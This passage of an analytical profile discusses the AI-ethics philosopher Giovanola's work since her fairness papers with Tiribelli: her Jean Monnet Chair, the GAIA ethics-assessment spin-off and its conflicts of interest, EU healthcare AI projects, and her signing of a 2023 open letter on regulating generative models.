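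Tiribelli's own summary of the healthcare paper is milder than the original. In *Beyond Bias and Discrimination*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Tiribelli (2023) says that patients should get social support when a request for justification goes unanswered, but she does not mention prohibition. This weakens the proposal considerably, because a company that faces no ban has much less reason to build a system whose decisions can be justified.

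Even a strict right to justification would miss some injustices if it depended on individual requests. A Black patient who learned that a hospital ranked her by past spending could not tell that the method put Black patients at a disadvantage without comparing many patients' cases. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, a paper on the legitimacy of clinical AI, proposes that health systems publicly report how the benefits, burdens and errors of AI are distributed. Such reports would cover what individual explanations leave out, and would need the group comparisons that Giovanola and Tiribelli regard as insufficient.

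### Later use of the argument

In December 2025, Macerata's online repository listed 30 citations for *Weapons* in Scopus and 23 in Web of Science. These counts are respectable for a philosophical article, but they do not measure how many of the citing authors adopted its definition of fairness. The repository lists one Scopus citation for the Italian version.

The wider debate has moved in the same direction. In *Beyond Distributions*, a 2024 workshop paper, Wegner, Decker and Leicht-Scholten outline a review of research that judges algorithms by their effects on power and social relations as well as on distribution. They draw on Anderson, the American political theorist Iris Marion Young and others, but do not cite Giovanola and Tiribelli. They admit that getting concrete guidance from this research is a challenge. The healthcare paper offers somewhat more guidance, since it at least assigns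 separate tasks to designers and policymakers.

Tiribelli develops the argument most clearly in an article she wrote alone, *Inequalities and artificial intelligence* (2023). She repeats the criticism that parity models level out differences in a system's results while leaving real inequalities as they are. She would use AI to find out why a bias arises and which historical relations of power it reflects. She also objects that the principles of AI ethics come mainly from Western liberal philosophy, and recommends feminist ethics and the African philosophy of Ubuntu, which emphasises solidarity and people's ties to one another. Her main example is autonomy, but she cites her 2022 work with Giovanola for similar concerns about fairness. Her objection applies to that work too, since the healthcare paper takes its three requirements from Rawls and Forst.

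## What has she done and said about AI since the fairness papers?

Since 2022 Giovanola has spent less time defining fairness and more time getting people to use AI ethics. She has taught it under a European Union chair, co-founded a company that sells ethical assessments, led or advised several EU projects, and written about a dozen papers with engineers.

### The Jean Monnet Chair

Jean Monnet Chairs are posts in European Union studies that professors hold at their own universities. Giovanola's chair, "Ethics for inclusive digital Europe" (EDIT), ran from 1 November 2022 to 31 October 2025. The EU covered its full cost of €50,000, according to the University of Macerata's project page, *EDIT*. That is less than €17,000 a year, far too little to pay a professor, so the grant added teaching and events to a job she already had. Tiribelli was the chair's "key person", according to Argumenta.

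EDIT aimed to improve teaching on ethics and digital technologies, in universities and elsewhere, to help the public understand the technologies they use, and to produce knowledge for EU policymakers. It promised to take an approach that "goes beyond legal compliance" and to strengthen European identity and the EU's approach to technology "as a global model". The project assumed that the EU's approach deserves to be a model, which is itself an ethical question.

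According to her CV, Giovanola gave a talk at the Harvard Kennedy School about two weeks into the chair, with the same title as the chair. In June 2023 she held a workshop on the ethics and political theory of the digital age in Portonovo, near Ancona. She spoke about AI at five high schools in 2023 and 2024, and in January 2024 she taught a course on AI in healthcare for DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy. All this fits the three aims, although she lists only the workshop as an EDIT event. She gives no student numbers and names no EU policy that the chair influenced. The university last updated the project page in July 2024, before the chair ended, and describes plans there rather than results.

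In July 2023 the newspaper *La Stampa* called EDIT the first chair in Europe devoted to the ethics of AI. The university does not claim this on the project page, where it describes the subject more broadly as digital technologies, "especially" those based on AI. EDIT was also a three-year grant to a sitting professor, not the new professorship that most readers would take "first chair" to mean.

The chair seems to have ended on schedule. Giovanola's CV dates it "2022-present" in one list and "2022-2025" in another, but the University of Macerata wrote in 2024 that she "holds" the chair and by 2026 referred to it in the past tense. She also had a second Jean Monnet grant, for a network on digitalisation and e-governance. According to the University of Macerata's *ENDE*, that project began in September 2023, while the chair was still running, and was due to end in August 2026. Tallinn University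 of Technology coordinated it, and Macerata was one of 13 partners.

### GAIA, a company that sells ethics assessments

Giovanola co-founded GAIA srl, an academic spin-off, in 2023 and presides over it. The University of Macerata's *Spin-off* defines such a company as one that makes commercial use of the university's research results, and says that the university may authorise its own staff to take part. The university describes GAIA's business as "ethical and legal AI impact assessment", and the University of Turin adds risk assessment. A hospital might use such a service before buying a diagnostic program, to check whether it works equally well for all patients and complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

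Public money helped to launch the company. Giovanola lists €190,000 from Next Appennino, a programme for the parts of central Italy hit by the earthquakes of 2009 and 2016, and €191,100 from the Marche region to develop products and services in AI ethics. Together these grants are worth more than seven times as much as the Jean Monnet Chair. She names no clients or private investors.

Selling ethics assessments creates a conflict of interest if the client pays for a judgement on its own product, as is usual in auditing. An assessor who often gives unfavourable assessments may lose customers. Critics made the same complaint about credit-rating agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. Giovanola also has a conflict of her own, because she helps to define ethical AI as a scholar and, as president of GAIA, gains when organisations pay to have their systems judged by such definitions.

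This does not make the company a bad idea, because somebody has to assess these systems, and a moral philosopher may notice things that a lawyer or an engineer would miss. The university's permission allows her to take part, but it does not protect an assessment from client pressure. GAIA could offer some protection by publishing its methods and client list, and by refusing to assess systems that its own people helped to build. The public descriptions of the company mention no such rules, and Giovanola does not discuss the conflict in her CV.

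The right to justification, which she and Tiribelli defended in 2022, is a stricter test. If GAIA gives a hospital a confidential report, only the hospital gets the reasons, not its patients. The company would meet the test only if its clients agreed to share the findings with the people they concern.

### Her part in the EU projects

On her CV, Giovanola uses "principal investigator" both for EU projects she coordinates and for those in which she leads only Macerata's team. The sums in the table come from her CV, and most cover the work of several institutions.

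| Project | Years | Her role | EU contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINITIALISE | 2021-2024 | Leader of Macerata's team | €898,712.50 |
| EDIT | 2022-2025 | Chair holder | €50,000 |
| ENDE | 2023-2026 | Leader of Macerata's team | €40,000 |
| EthicAI4Care | 2024-2027 | Coordinator | €400,000 |
| JUSTHEALTH | Awarded in 2025 | Principal investigator | €2,291,574.24 |
| alignAI | Since 2025 | Member of the external advisory board | Not listed |

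REINITIALISE aimed to build fundamental rights and ethical principles into the design and use of digital health services. Giovanola was its principal investigator for Macerata only, according to *University of Macerata*, a profile of the university on the website of a later project, Ethic AI 4 Care. In December 2021 she organised a REINITIALISE workshop on "ethics by design", which means dealing with ethical questions while building a system instead of reviewing the finished product.

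She took that idea into EthicAI4Care, a project to produce a training framework in ethics by design for healthcare. She runs the whole of this project. According to the University of Macerata's *EthicAI4Care*, her university coordinates a group of the universities of Helsinki, Ghent, Porto and Amsterdam, Tallinn University of Technology, and the Italian company The Way. The university justifies the project by citing an International Monetary Fund figure that digital technology and AI affect around 60% of today's jobs, but the IMF gave that figure for advanced economies and estimated about 40% for the world.

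Ethic AI 4 Care scheduled its partners' first in-person meeting for two days in May. Giovanola and Tiribelli were to present a framework for trustworthy AI in healthcare, and the partners would then spend the afternoon working on it. Of all Giovanola's projects, this one has the best chance of making the 2022 argument usable in a hospital, because the people who train medical staff will need practical methods.

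JUSTHEALTH is by far the largest grant, and her CV is the only source for it. The project, "Building a Decolonized Ethics and Governance Framework for Just and Trustworthy AI in Healthcare", is a doctoral network under the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie scheme, which pays for groups of universities and other organisations to train doctoral researchers. Giovanola lists herself as principal investigator, which could mean that she leads the whole network or only Macerata's part of it.

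The word "decolonized" suggests a change of direction and recalls Tiribelli's objection that AI ethics is too Western. It conflicts with the aims of EDIT, since someone who wants to decolonize the ethics of AI can hardly assume that the rest of the world should follow the EU.

She has a smaller role in alignAI, a project on aligning large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with the values of society. She sits on its advisory board, which comments on other people's work, so her membership shows that the project's leaders wanted her opinion but not much about what she thinks of alignment. She has similar duties as an independent expert on AI ethics in three other EU projects. One of them, AInCP, is testing AI for assessing and treating children with cerebral palsy that affects one side of the body. The other two are about soil, and the most likely ethical question there is who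 may use the farmers' data.

### Papers with engineers

Giovanola's list of publications for 2023 to 2025 includes 12 papers with engineers and computer scientists. Tiribelli co-wrote ten of them and Emanuele Frontoni nine. The papers deal with the ethics of AI in settings that include museums and monuments, wards for premature babies, shops that study their customers on camera, and the fashion industry. One of several papers on cultural heritage received an honourable mention for best paper at a 2023 engineering ethics conference at Purdue University.

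"Uncovering Ethical Biases in Publicly Available Fetal Ultrasound Datasets" (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) is the closest to her earlier work. Giovanola and Tiribelli wrote it with Frontoni and three other researchers. Many developers train their programs on the same public collections of scans, because collecting new scans is slow and raises privacy problems. If a collection leaves out some groups of pregnant women, every program trained on it may do worse for them, as Watson for Oncology did for Chinese patients. The study fits her earlier argument that non-discrimination is one part of fairness, and engineers already know how to check data for bias.

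Two other papers deal with measurement, which the healthcare paper lacked. A 2023 paper presents a "quantitative model" for assessing ethical risks in information technology, and a 2024 paper offers a framework to "assess and quantify" the trustworthiness of AI in remote sensing, the study of the earth from satellites and aircraft.

Numerical scores would make ethical assessments easier to compare and to sell, but they also carry a risk that Giovanola's theory helps to explain. Suppose an assessor marks a hospital's program out of ten for how fairly it distributes care and for how far it treats patients as equals. A program that gets nine for distribution and three for equal treatment has the same average as one that gets six for both, yet it may be humiliating to use. In her view, fair shares and equal standing are separate demands of justice, so a high mark for one should not make up for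 a low mark for the other. An assessment based on that view would report both marks and set a minimum for each.

### Manipulation, work and business

Fairness usually involves comparing people, but a system can treat everyone alike and still do harm. If a video site keeps all its users watching for an hour longer than they meant to, it harms their autonomy, their ability to direct their lives by their own reasons. In 2023 Giovanola, Mario De Caro and the philosopher Sofia Bonicalzi edited a special issue of the journal *Topoi* on digital technologies and human decision-making. They also wrote an article for it on autonomy and recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, products or news a person sees next.

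Manipulation has since become one of her regular subjects. In August 2024 she discussed "hyperpersuasion" and neurorights (proposed legal protections for people's brains and mental privacy) on Italian state television. In 2025 she gave two talks on disinformation and manipulation as dangers to democracy, one in Florence in May about algorithmic intermediaries, the systems that stand between people and information, and one in Seoul in July about generative AI. She also supervises a doctoral thesis on AI ethics and persuasion.

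Much of her public speaking is to business audiences. Since 2023 she has spoken at Deloitte, the energy company Enel, the staffing firm Adecco and a local branch of the employers' federation Confindustria, often about AI and the future of work. She has also spoken at the study centre of the trade union CISL, but she speaks to companies and managers far more often than to unions. She gave a keynote in September 2024 whose title described ethics as "a driver of technological innovation". Businesses are likely to welcome that message, but it is less useful to a manager whose most profitable system is unfair.

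In 2025 she published two books for different readers. *Intelligenze*, written with De Caro and published by il Mulino, is about the ethics and politics of AI. *Etica e intelligenza artificiale per l'impresa*, which she wrote alone, is for businesses. She also published a chapter that year on AI ethics in small and medium-sized firms. She has a contract with Springer for a book with the philosopher Roberta Sala on reasonableness in the digital age. In Rawls's sense, reasonable people propose fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do.

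### Regulation and the risks of advanced AI

Giovanola took her clearest position on regulation when she and many others signed the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter dated 26 November 2023. They asked the Italian government to support clear rules for generative models in the AI Act. The EU was then in the last weeks of negotiating the law, and Italy, France and Germany had just proposed that makers of the largest models should follow codes of conduct instead. Tiribelli also signed, as did the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

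The signatories listed several faults of generative models, including unexplained errors, secrecy about training data, and how easily people can use them to produce disinformation. But their main argument was economic. A few large companies, mostly outside Europe, make the models, and many small European firms build products on them. If the law applied only to the finished products, the small firms would be responsible for faults in models they do not control. Rules for the makers would place that responsibility on the companies that know the models best. The signatories thought voluntary codes were not enough because nobody can punish a company for breaking them.

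The argument is good, and the final act, which the EU adopted in 2024, placed duties on the makers of general-purpose models. The letter also bears on Tafani's charge that AI ethics helps companies avoid regulation. Whatever GAIA's clients may want from an assessment, its president has publicly asked for binding law. She signed with her university title and her Jean Monnet Chair and did not mention GAIA, which she had founded that year. The omission is minor, since most of the academics who signed gave only academic posts. But a company that sells legal assessments of AI stands to gain from new law, and readers of the letter might have liked to know of her connection to one.

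The letter also contains the only statement on the risks of advanced AI that carries her name. The signatories said it was hard to judge the longer-term effects of generative models, including "existential risks for democracy, science and work", by which they meant threats to institutions and ways of life. Six months earlier, Bengio and Russell had signed a different statement, which compared the risk of human extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Giovanola's signature on the Italian letter does not commit her to that view.
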